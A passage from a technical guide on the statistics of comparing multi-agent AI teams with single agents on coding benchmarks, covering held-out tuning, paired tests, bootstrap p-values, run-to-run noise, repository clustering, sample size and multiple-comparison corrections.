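Tuning on the test tasks can bias the comparison more when the suite is small. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good prompts, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten will score about 6 points above average by luck. If the researcher does this for the team but uses one fixed prompt for the single agent, those 6 points will appear as uplift.

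A fairer procedure sets some tasks aside for tuning:

1. Divide the suite at random within each difficulty level, for example into 40 tasks for tuning and 160 for the test.
2. Allow both sides the same number of variants, say ten each, and a similar amount of staff time. Write down every variant, including the failures.
3. Choose the variant with the best score on the tuning tasks that stays within the agreed cost limit.
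4. Freeze both setups and run them on the test tasks.

Giving each side the same number of variants is simpler than giving each the same tuning budget in dollars. Matching dollars would handicap a team that costs six times as much per run, because it would get only a sixth as many tries. Both choices are defensible, so the tester should report the number of variants and the cost of tuning each side.

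Testers also have to retune the baseline when the model or harness changes. The probe sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 1.5. A tester who kept the sentence in GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline would measure an uplift of about 4.3 points on the 16 hard tasks, compared with 2.8 over an agent with no extra instructions.

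## Testing the difference task by task

GPT-6.1 Sol's team had a 2.8-point lead on the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, and a swing of 45 points on a single task would be enough to produce it. So even with a strong baseline, a tester has to ask how much the uplift would change if the suite had contained other tasks of the same kind.

Testers usually run both setups on the same tasks and analyse the paired differences, *D<sub>i</sub>* = *T<sub>i</sub>* − *S<sub>i</sub>*, where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the team's score on task *i* and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the single agent's. The mean of these differences is the uplift, and their spread shows how precise that estimate is.

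Take an invented suite of 100 tasks with binary scoring, which each setup runs once:

| | Single agent passes | Single agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team passes | 55 | 11 |
| Team fails | 5 | 29 |

The team passes 66 of the 100 tasks and the single agent passes 60, an uplift of 6 percentage points. The paired difference is +100 on the 11 tasks that only the team passes, −100 on the 5 that only the single agent passes, and zero on the other 84.

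### Why both setups need the same tasks

If the team had run on a different sample of 100 tasks from the single agent, its tasks might have been easier, and the 6-point difference could reflect that. When both setups attempt the same tasks, a very hard task lowers both scores without changing the difference.

A task-by-task comparison requires both runs to use exactly the same task. TeamBench, for example, generates each task from a template and a random seed. A different seed can change field names or move the bug, so paired runs must share both the template and the seed.

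Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. They treat the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the measured uplift and the uplift on that larger set:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(S) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(T,S)}{n}}$$

Var(*T*) and Var(*S*) measure how much each setup's score varies from task to task. An unpaired analysis omits the covariance, Cov(*T*, *S*), which is positive when the two setups tend to succeed on the same tasks.

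In the example, Var(*T*) is 66 × 34 = 2,244 and Var(*S*) is 60 × 40 = 2,400. If the two setups succeeded independently, they would both pass about 39.6 of the 100 tasks (0.66 × 0.60 × 100). They both pass 55, and the excess of 15.4 gives a covariance of 1,540.

| Analysis | Variance of the difference | Standard error | 95% interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2,244 + 2,400 = 4,644 | 6.8 points | 6 ± 13.4, or −7.4 to +19.4 |
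| Paired | 4,644 − 2 × 1,540 = 1,564 | 4.0 points | 6 ± 7.8, or −1.8 to +13.8 |

Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a tester repeated the experiment many times with new tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true uplift. Both intervals include zero, so the team's lead could be due to chance. But pairing cut the variance by two thirds, so an unpaired comparison would need almost 300 tasks per setup to be as precise.

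Miller calls this a "free" gain, because the tester has already run everything the calculation needs. If the two setups' scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example has that correlation but puts the reduction at a third, which does not match the paper's own formula.)

A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of similarly accurate models and agents on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks. The standard error of the paired difference was usually about as large as that of one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 would produce. A team and a single agent that use the same model may agree more often than those pairs did, and Wang expects larger reductions in standard error in controlled experiments with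 similar models.

One of Wang's examples compares two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not show a clear difference between them. A paired analysis of the same results found a difference of 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

### The paired bootstrap

The ±1.96 rule assumes that the mean difference follows a bell curve. The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the observed tasks instead:

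1. Make a table with one row per task, containing the team's score and the single agent's score.
2. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement. Some tasks will appear two or three times, and about 37 won't appear at all.
3. Calculate the mean difference between the two scores in the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 mean differences.
5. Sort them and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

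For the example, this gives an interval from about −2 to +14, almost the same as the formula's.

Step 2 has to keep each task's two scores together. If the tester draws one set of tasks for the team and another for the single agent, the covariance disappears and the interval becomes as wide as the unpaired one.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many tasks, since the formula gives nearly the same answer with less work. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula. For example, a tester can resample tasks, keeping each task's costs with its scores, and get an interval for the ratio of the team's mean cost to the single agent's.

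### Bootstrap intervals and bootstrap p-values

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the setups were equal. The 10,000 uplifts from the paired bootstrap cannot be used directly to calculate it, because they cluster around the observed +6 rather than around zero. A little over half of them are +6 or higher, and roughly half would reach the observed uplift with almost any data.

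To get a p-value, the tester has to subtract the observed uplift from every paired difference before resampling, so that the differences average zero. In the example, about 16% of the resampled means are at least 6 points from zero in either direction, so p is about 0.16. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements the test this way and calculates the confidence interval separately.

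Some researchers skip centring the bootstrap differences before calculating the p-value. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) correctly uses the same resampled examples for every method, but its p-value is the share of uncentred differences that fall on the opposite side of zero from the observed effect. On the invented suite, that share would be about 8%.

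The shortcut gives half the centred p-value here because the resampled uplifts are spread almost symmetrically around +6. With skewed differences, the two calculations could disagree more. The larger problem is that the researcher chooses the direction of the test after seeing which method won. If two methods are equally good, the researcher will still find a "significant" winner at the 5% threshold about 10% of the time.

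### Other tests on the same 100 tasks

Several other tests apply to paired scores, and they do not give quite the same answer:

| Test | How it works | p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Divides the mean difference by its standard error | 0.13 |
| Centred paired bootstrap | Resamples the differences after shifting their mean to zero | about 0.16 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Swaps the two setups' scores at random within each task | 0.21 |
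| Exact McNemar test | Treats each disagreement as a coin toss | 0.21 |
| McNemar mid-p test | As above, but counts the observed split at half weight | 0.14 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 tasks on which one setup passed and the other failed. If the setups were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour the team as the single agent. The exact p-value is the probability that 16 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 5:

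$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = 0.21$$

The 84 tasks on which both setups passed or both failed play no part, because they contain no information about which setup is better.

The sign-flip test works with partial scores too. It gives every paired difference a random plus or minus sign, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. With binary scores, this is the same as tossing a coin to decide which system wins each task they disagree on, so the test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

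All five p-values are well above 0.05, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion here. It can when p-values are closer to 0.05, and each test has its own weaknesses.

The t-test can mislead when a few tasks account for most of the difference. Suppose a team gains 1 point on each of 49 tasks and 90 points on the last one, where the single agent's program doesn't start. The mean uplift is 2.8 points, but it would be 1 point without the last task. The centred bootstrap has the same problem, because its results depend heavily on how often it draws that task.

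The sign-flip test assumes that swapping the two setups would not change the pattern of results on any task, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages. A team that gains 2 points on most tasks and loses 40 on a few could have an average uplift of zero and still break that assumption. On a small suite, the p-value would then be unreliable as a test of the average.

McNemar's test requires binary scores, so a tester would have to convert ProgramBench's partial scores to pass or fail before using it. A team that raised every program from passing 60% of its tests to passing 90% would then show no improvement.

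The exact version is also too cautious, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), which calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. A test with a 5% threshold should raise a false alarm up to 5% of the time, but the exact test did so at most 3.7% of the time, even with up to 100 pairs, which makes it more likely to miss a real difference. The mid-p version came closer to 5% without exceeding it in any combination.

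Fagerland and colleagues recommend against both the exact test and the approximate test with a continuity correction. These are the two versions that evalci offers. It uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and the corrected test otherwise. A tester who uses evalci for binary scores can add the mid-p value with a line of code.

### When the suite is small

The formula and the bootstrap both become unreliable when the two setups get different results on only a few tasks. Suppose that, in a suite of 20 tasks, the team passes 4 that the single agent fails, and the single agent passes none that the team fails. The uplift is 20 points. A paired t-test gives p = 0.04 and the bootstrap interval runs from +5 to +40, so the gain looks real by both methods. However, the exact McNemar and sign-flip tests give p = 0.125, which is not significant at the 5% level.

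The cautious result from the exact tests is justified here. If the setups were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same setup one time in eight. The bootstrap doesn't account for this because it only redraws tasks already in the sample. The sample has no task on which the single agent wins, so none of the 10,000 repetitions can include one.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often this kind of problem occurs. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve behind the ±1.96 rule. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 binary questions, so they knew the true value each time and could count how often each type of interval contained it. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For paired comparisons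 on small samples, intervals from both the formula and the bootstrap contained the true value much less often than intended.

Bowyer and colleagues' alternative is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a broad assumption about the two success rates and their correlation and updates it with the results. In the paired simulations, its coverage stayed close to the intended 95%, even on small samples. But they drew the simulated success rates and correlations from the same assumption the method started with, which gave it an advantage. In other simulations, where the assumption was wrong, the method still generally did at least as well as the formula.

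Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their recommendations suggest, because Miller's argument is about evaluations with many questions. It is harder to decide whether software suites have enough tasks for that argument to apply. Most of the team comparisons described so far used between 10 and 200 tasks. For binary scores, the number of tasks on which the two systems' results differ is a better guide than the total number of tasks, and the invented suite has only 16 such tasks out of 100. Its interval of −1.8 to +13.8 is therefore probably slightly too narrow.

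For suites of this size, it is reasonable to report the paired interval with a sign-flip p-value, and to look closely at the data if the two disagree. One evalci call can return both a bootstrap interval and a permutation p-value, so the disagreement in the 20-task example would be easy to see.

With very few pairs, no result can reach significance. If *k* paired differences are non-zero, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is 2/2<sup>*k*</sup>. For five differences this is 0.06, so a tester needs at least six, all in the same direction, to get below 0.05. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol that compares two training methods over several random seeds, using a paired bootstrap interval and a sign-flip test. With three seeds, the protocol never declared a significant difference, and it could not have, because the sign-flip test's two-sided p-value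 is at least 0.25 with three pairs.

### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Many leaderboards print a separate interval for each setup. In the invented suite, these would be 66 ± 9.3 for the team and 60 ± 9.6 for the single agent. The intervals overlap widely, so a reader might conclude that the two setups are equally good.

Those intervals depend only on the totals, 66 and 60, and the same totals can come from very different results:

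| Both pass | Only the team passes | Only the single agent passes | Neither passes | Paired 95% interval | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 34 | +1.3 to +10.7 | 0.03 |
| 55 | 11 | 5 | 29 | −1.8 to +13.8 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 14 | −7.2 to +19.2 | 0.46 |

In the top row, the team passes every task the single agent passes, plus six more. This is fairly good evidence that the team is better, although the separate intervals overlap just as much as in the other rows.

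Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict, even for unpaired results. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. In an unpaired test, the difference is significant at about 2.77 standard errors (1.96 × √2), because the errors in two independent scores partly cancel. A paired test can usually detect an even smaller difference.

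The mistake is common, and Tran and Kiela's rough test is one example. In TeamBench's mixed-model experiment, Kim, Kim and colleagues note that the intervals for the three Planner models overlap and suggest that the choice of Planner matters less than the choice of Executor or Verifier. Every combination ran on the same 25 tasks, so they could have compared the Planners task by task.

A paired interval that includes zero doesn't show equality either. The interval from −1.8 to +13.8 is compatible with no uplift and with an uplift of 13 points, which most developers would pay for. To argue that two setups are practically equal, a tester should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, say 3 points either way, and check that the whole interval lies within that range.

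### Vals AI's comparison of teams and higher effort

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) is one of the few team comparisons that give a paired interval for every uplift. It used 50 tasks from Vibe Code Bench, each of which involves building a complete web application from a product specification. Browser agents test the finished application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests that pass. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked alone and as the lead agent of a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Each of these eight setups ran once on every task.

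| Model and effort | Score, single → team | Uplift (95% interval) | Cost per app, single → team | Median minutes, single → team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6 → 84.9 | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 → 90.4 | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 → 91.2 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
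| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 → 93.2 | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only Sol's uplift at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005, paired t-test). The p-values for the others range from 0.16 to 0.81.

The three non-significant results don't all mean the same thing. For Opus at medium effort, the interval makes a gain of more than 2.5 points unlikely, and the team cost more than twice as much, so there is little reason to use it on tasks like these. At maximum effort, the interval extends to 8.3 points, so the team might be considerably better, but it costs $98 more per application and the study is too small to tell whether the extra spending improves the results.

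The team's uplift for Sol is significant at medium effort but not at maximum effort. Showing that the team helps less at maximum effort requires testing the difference between the two uplifts. That difference is 5.9 points, and if the errors in the two uplifts were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 12, so the evidence is borderline. With the scores for each application, Vals AI could test this properly by subtracting the uplift at maximum effort from the uplift at medium effort on each application.

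For Sol, raising effort improved the score more than adding a team did. Going from medium to maximum effort took the single agent from 77.6 to 89.0, a gain of 11.4 points, while adding a team at medium effort gained 7.3 points. The single agent at maximum effort therefore scored 4.1 points higher than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much ($4.82 versus $3.07) and took three times as long.

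The costs differ, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison, and the study has no single agent that costs about $3. Linear interpolation between the two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5 at $3.07, 1.4 points below the team's 84.9. But extra effort often helps most at first, so a single agent at an intermediate setting could plausibly have matched the team, and this would be inexpensive to test.

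A buyer who can choose between the models could instead use a single Opus agent at medium effort, which scored 91.5 for $4.08. That is a higher score at a lower cost than Sol at maximum effort, alone or with a team. The leads of 2.5 and 1.1 points could be due to chance, but because Opus costs less, it only needs to match Sol's score to be the better buy.

Vals AI's team instructions also told the lead agent to "integrate and verify the result". Some of the 7.3-point uplift could come from that instruction or from the extra spending, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. The significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it cannot show which difference between the setups caused it.

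The intervals may be unreliable because there are only 50 applications and most scores are close to 100. If one single-agent application fails to start and scores zero while the team's version scores 90, that adds 1.8 points to the average uplift. Four such applications would account for nearly all of Sol's 7.3 points. A sign-flip test and a plot of the 50 differences would show whether the result depends on a few such failures.

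### TeamBench's half a point

TeamBench's average uplift of 0.5 points on 155 tasks (p = 0.20) is harder to assess because the published figures are inconsistent. Kim, Kim and colleagues say they calculated the p-value using a paired bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions.

A reader can check a result like this by calculating the standard error from the uplift and the p-value. A two-sided p of 0.20 means the uplift is 1.28 standard errors, so the standard error would have to be about 0.4 points. If the test was one-sided, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

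The paper also reports that the team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the 31 tasks (one fifth of the total) where the single agent scored lowest. The 95% interval is 5.8 to 25.7, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a standard deviation of about 28 points for the task-by-task differences. If the differences vary about as much on the other 124 tasks, the standard error for all 155 is 28 / √155, or a little over 2 points. An uplift of 0.5 points would then give a p-value of about 0.8.

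The spread could be smaller on the other tasks, but not by enough to explain the discrepancy. The lowest fifth of tasks makes up a fifth of the average, so its uncertainty alone gives the overall uplift a standard error of at least 1 point. Even at 1 point, p would be about 0.6 for a two-sided test and 0.3 for a one-sided test.

The average uplift of +0.5 points is also inconsistent with the results for the individual fifths. The team gained 15.7 and 8.8 points in the two lowest fifths and lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points in each of the other three. Since the fifths are equal in size, the overall uplift should be the mean of these five figures, which lies between −0.5 and +0.2.

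Kim, Kim and colleagues report that they used a paired bootstrap to calculate the p-value and give the number of repetitions, but they don't say in the methods section or the appendix whether the test was one-sided or whether they centred the differences on zero. TeamBench's website repeats the +0.5 and the p-value without a method, and a chart there covers 147 tasks instead of 155. The website also lists the team's average score as 0.592 both with and without its Verifier, whereas the paper reports a gap of 5.5 points. Some of the figures may therefore come from different versions of the data, but the published material is not enough to confirm this.

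The p-value of 0.20 is best ignored until someone recalculates it from the task scores. An uplift of 0.5 with a standard error of a little over 2 points would have a 95% interval from about −4 to +5. Kim, Kim and colleagues are still right that the team was not significantly better than the single agent on average. But that interval includes average gains and losses of several points, so the figures don't show that the two setups are equally good.

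## Repeated runs, sample size and multiple comparisons

An agent rarely writes the same program twice, even when the task, model and harness stay the same. On 30 ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Lyu and colleagues found that the team's uplift over the single agent changed sign on 10 tasks when they repeated the comparison. If the two setups were equally good on every task, the sign would change on about 15, so which setup wins on a particular task is largely luck.

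The mean uplift is therefore uncertain because the suite could have contained other tasks and each run could have gone differently. Adding tasks reduces both sources of uncertainty, but rerunning the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

Suppose both setups could attempt a task endlessly. The difference between their long-run average scores is the true difference for that task. It varies from task to task, with variance ω². Individual runs scatter around their long-run averages, with an average variance of σ<sub>T</sub>² for the team and σ<sub>S</sub>² for the single agent. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each setup per task, the formulas given by Miller lead to:

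$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{uplift}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{k}\right)$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Because *k* divides only the run variances, rerunning the suite can never reduce the standard error below ω/√*n*.

Vals AI's interval for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, +2.3 to +12.4 on 50 tasks, makes a useful example. Half its width is about 5 points, so the standard error is about 2.6 and the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 18 (2.6 × √50), for a variance of about 325. Each setup ran only once per task, so nobody knows how much of that variance comes from the runs. If the runs account for 225 and the true task differences for 100, other designs would have had these standard errors:

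| Tasks | Runs of each setup per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 3 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | 1.4 points |
| 150 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 0.8 points |

Running 150 tasks once gives a more precise estimate than running 50 tasks three times, for the same number of runs. Reruns are therefore mainly useful once the tester has used every task in the suite. If the variance were split the other way round, with 225 from the tasks and 100 from the runs, three runs per task would lower the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.3.

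A tester who runs each setup once per task doesn't have to widen the paired interval for run noise, because the spread of the paired differences already includes the noise from both runs. But the tester can't tell from single runs how much of that spread would disappear with more runs.

Wang found that when two similar models attempt the same questions, run noise usually makes up most of the noise in the comparison. In a comparison of two versions of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each version's results over five neighbouring training checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

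The gap between a team and a single agent may vary more from task to task than the gap between two versions of one model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes less of the variation on agent leaderboards to lasting differences between models than to harnesses, benchmarks and individual tasks combined. Some harnesses suit certain tasks better than others. If the same is true of teams, ω² could be large, and reruns would help less than Wang's results suggest.

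Two runs of each setup on a few dozen tasks are enough for a rough estimate of how the variance splits between runs and tasks. The tester should calculate the variance between runs for each task and then average over tasks, which is much more reliable than comparing whole-suite scores. In an example by Wang, an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, with a 50% chance of success each time. The variance estimated from the five suite scores is typically off by about 70%, compared with about 3% when estimated task by task.

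### Why three runs of the suite are not enough

Many benchmark papers report the standard deviation of scores from three runs of the suite, which measures only run noise. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, acknowledges that its standard deviations don't account for variation from the choice of its 32 applications. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone.

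The omission can be large. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times. It fully completed 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. The standard deviation of its success rate over the five runs was at most 1.8 points. But the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, since another 50 tasks could easily have included more that it always fails.

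An interval can leave out task sampling if the question concerns only the tasks in the suite. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which tests agents on rewritten versions of 28 SWE-bench Verified tasks, states that its intervals cover run variation on those tasks but not task sampling. Most developers want to know how a team of agents will do on their own future work, so they need an interval that covers both.

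Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculate in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that, at their median level of run noise, detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Running two agents 36 times each on 500 tasks means 36,000 attempts, and the result still shows only which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

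### How much runs vary in practice

Those calculations use the largest published measurement of run-to-run variation, which covers 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), and ran each combination ten times. For each combination, the standard deviation of the score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

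Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical, because small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word. On one Django task, two runs of the same agent at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

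The three models were far from the frontier even in early 2026, and stronger agents may vary less between runs. Scores also vary more on small suites. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the standard deviation over three identical runs ranged from 0.87 points on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks to 4.00 points on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

For binary scores, a convenient measure of run noise is the flip rate, the share of tasks that change between pass and fail when the same setup runs twice. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, the flip rate was 11.5% across 980 tasks. If both setups in a comparison have a flip rate *f* and each runs once on *n* tasks, run noise alone gives the uplift a standard error of √(*f*/*n*). At 11.5%, that is 3.4 percentage points on 100 tasks and 1.5 on 500.

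Results that change between runs mostly come from borderline tasks. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. In *AgentLens* (2026), a deliberately mid-range model gave inconsistent results on 16 of 32 test scenarios over five runs. Reruns are therefore most useful when many tasks are near the limit of what the agent can do.

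Partial scores also vary between runs. In the ProgramBench experiment by Lyu and colleagues, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. With one run of each setup on 30 tasks, run noise alone gives the uplift a standard error of at least 1.3 points (7 / √30), which is larger than the 1.2-point uplift they measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Rankings of many teams are even less stable. In TeamBench's role-mixing experiment, Kim, Kim and colleagues ran 27 teams with three random seeds. Rankings from different seeds correlated at only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order, and 28.9% of team-task pairs passed with some seeds and failed with others. A new seed can also change the details of a task, so some of this instability may come from the tasks rather than the runs. Kim, Kim and colleagues sensibly focus on the average effect of each role instead of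 the exact ranking.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied how much results vary between runs on a single task, in which each agent had to improve the code of a model that predicts flight delays. They ran three agents with two language models, 52 times per combination. When they compared two agents on the same language model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences they observed would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

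That many runs would still cover only one task. With 52 runs per agent, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka showed that a larger language model improved the results by 7.1 standard errors. One of the three agents seemed to benefit more than the others. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the larger model's advantage shrank from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations, and they could no longer distinguish that agent's extra benefit from chance.

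### Resampling runs, tasks and repositories

Several runs of one task are not independent evidence about the uplift on new tasks, so the tester should average each setup's runs on a task first and then resample tasks. In the example above, treating three runs on each of 50 tasks as 150 separate differences would give a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of the correct 1.9. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures the effect of adding skills to agents, resamples tasks because three repeats are too few to give a reliable standard error on their own.

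*PhysDesignBench* (2026) uses a nested bootstrap, which redraws tasks and then redraws the three runs within each selected task. The second step makes the interval somewhat too wide, because the three-run averages already contain run noise and redrawing the runs adds more. In the example, it would raise the standard error from 1.9 to 2.1. More usefully, every draw contains 16 design tasks and 10 reimplementation tasks, as the benchmark does. A tester could keep the proportions of easy, medium and hard tasks fixed in the same way.

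Tasks from the same repository are not fully independent either. A team that works well with Django's test suite may gain on many Django tasks at once, so the tester resamples whole repositories instead of single tasks in the paired bootstrap. Each resample draws, with replacement, as many repositories as the task suite contains and keeps all the tasks from each one.

The design effect shows how much grouping increases the variance of the uplift:

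$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (\bar{m} - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

Here *m̄* is the mean number of tasks per repository. ICC is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if paired differences from the same repository are no more alike than those from different repositories, and 1 if they are identical. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, or about 42 per repository. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 41 × 0.05, or about 3. The 500 tasks carry as much information as about 165 independent tasks, and the interval is 1.7 times as wide. The design effect is greater if some repositories have many more tasks than others.

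Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared models on MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions fall into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. The design effect was 1.88 for the typical pair of neighbouring models in the top ten. In one pair, the stronger model's lead came mostly from particular subjects, which raised the design effect to 31.5 even though the ICC was only 0.036. The number of questions needed to detect that lead rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

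Resampling 12 repositories tends to give an interval that is too narrow, just as resampling 12 tasks does. Nguyen tested small numbers of repositories with a wild cluster bootstrap, which works much like the sign-flip test. It reverses the sign of all the differences from a repository together, recalculates the ratio of the uplift to its standard error, and repeats this 9,999 times with new random signs. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as extreme as the one observed.

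### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real uplift of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold. To reach that, the true uplift must be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that an unlucky sample still reaches it four times out of five. The required number of tasks is therefore:

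$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times \text{standard deviation of the paired differences}}{\text{uplift}}\right)^2$$

The next table compares the Vals AI study, which used partial scores, with the hypothetical suite with binary scores, where the two setups had different results on 16 of 100 tasks.

| True uplift | Tasks needed with partial scores (standard deviation 18) | Tasks needed with binary scores (standard deviation 39.5) |
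|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 120 |
| 6 points | 70 | 340 |
| 3 points | 280 | 1,360 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 12,200 |

Detecting an uplift half as large takes four times as many tasks. Most of the team gains measured on whole programs are between 1 and 5 points, so many comparisons have too few tasks to detect them. With a standard deviation of 18, a comparison on all 200 ProgramBench tasks could detect an uplift of about 3.6 points. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with binary scores that disagree as often as in the invented suite, the smallest detectable uplift is about 14 points. On the 20-task subsets that Kim and colleagues used for each model in their scaling study, it would be about 25 points.

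These figures assume one run per task. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five. If all the variation came from differences between runs of the same task, five runs of each setup would lower the 14 points to about 6, but any variation between tasks would keep the figure higher.

In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. One input doesn't match the example's stated assumptions, and correcting it changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8. Even with unlimited runs, the corrected figure would fall only to 5.7.

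If the two setups have similar run noise but a team run costs more than a single-agent run, the tester gets the most precise result for the budget by running the single agent more often. When a team run costs four times as much, for example, the best ratio is two single-agent runs for every team run. The tester then divides each setup's run variance in the formula by that setup's number of runs.

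Standard sample-size calculators can also lead to samples that are too small. Many are designed for unpaired comparisons, so users with paired scores may multiply the result by 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. Kotawala shows that this gives only half the right number with three of the five formulas and tools tested. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the adjusted figure is 515 questions, but the comparison needs 1,028.

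Kotawala also proposes a resolution ratio for published results, which is the number of tasks in the suite divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. For the 6-point uplift in the invented suite, the ratio is 100 / 340, or 0.29. For Vals AI's 7.3-point uplift, it is almost exactly 1. Even though MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten had a ratio below 1.

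For a single comparison, the ratio adds no information to the p-value, and a ratio of 1 corresponds to p = 0.005. It is convenient for showing how much larger a suite would have to be, but it is a poor basis for planning the next study because the observed uplift may have been due to luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend instead using the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a team costs three times as much and a developer would pay that only for a gain of at least 5 points, the study should be large enough to detect a 5-point gain.

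### When a researcher tries many teams

Samway and colleagues tried 20 versions of their team. If 20 teams were no better than the single agent, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Such tests usually aren't independent, because all the teams share one baseline. If the single agent had an unlucky run, all 20 teams would look better than they are.

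The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here is an example with four teams:

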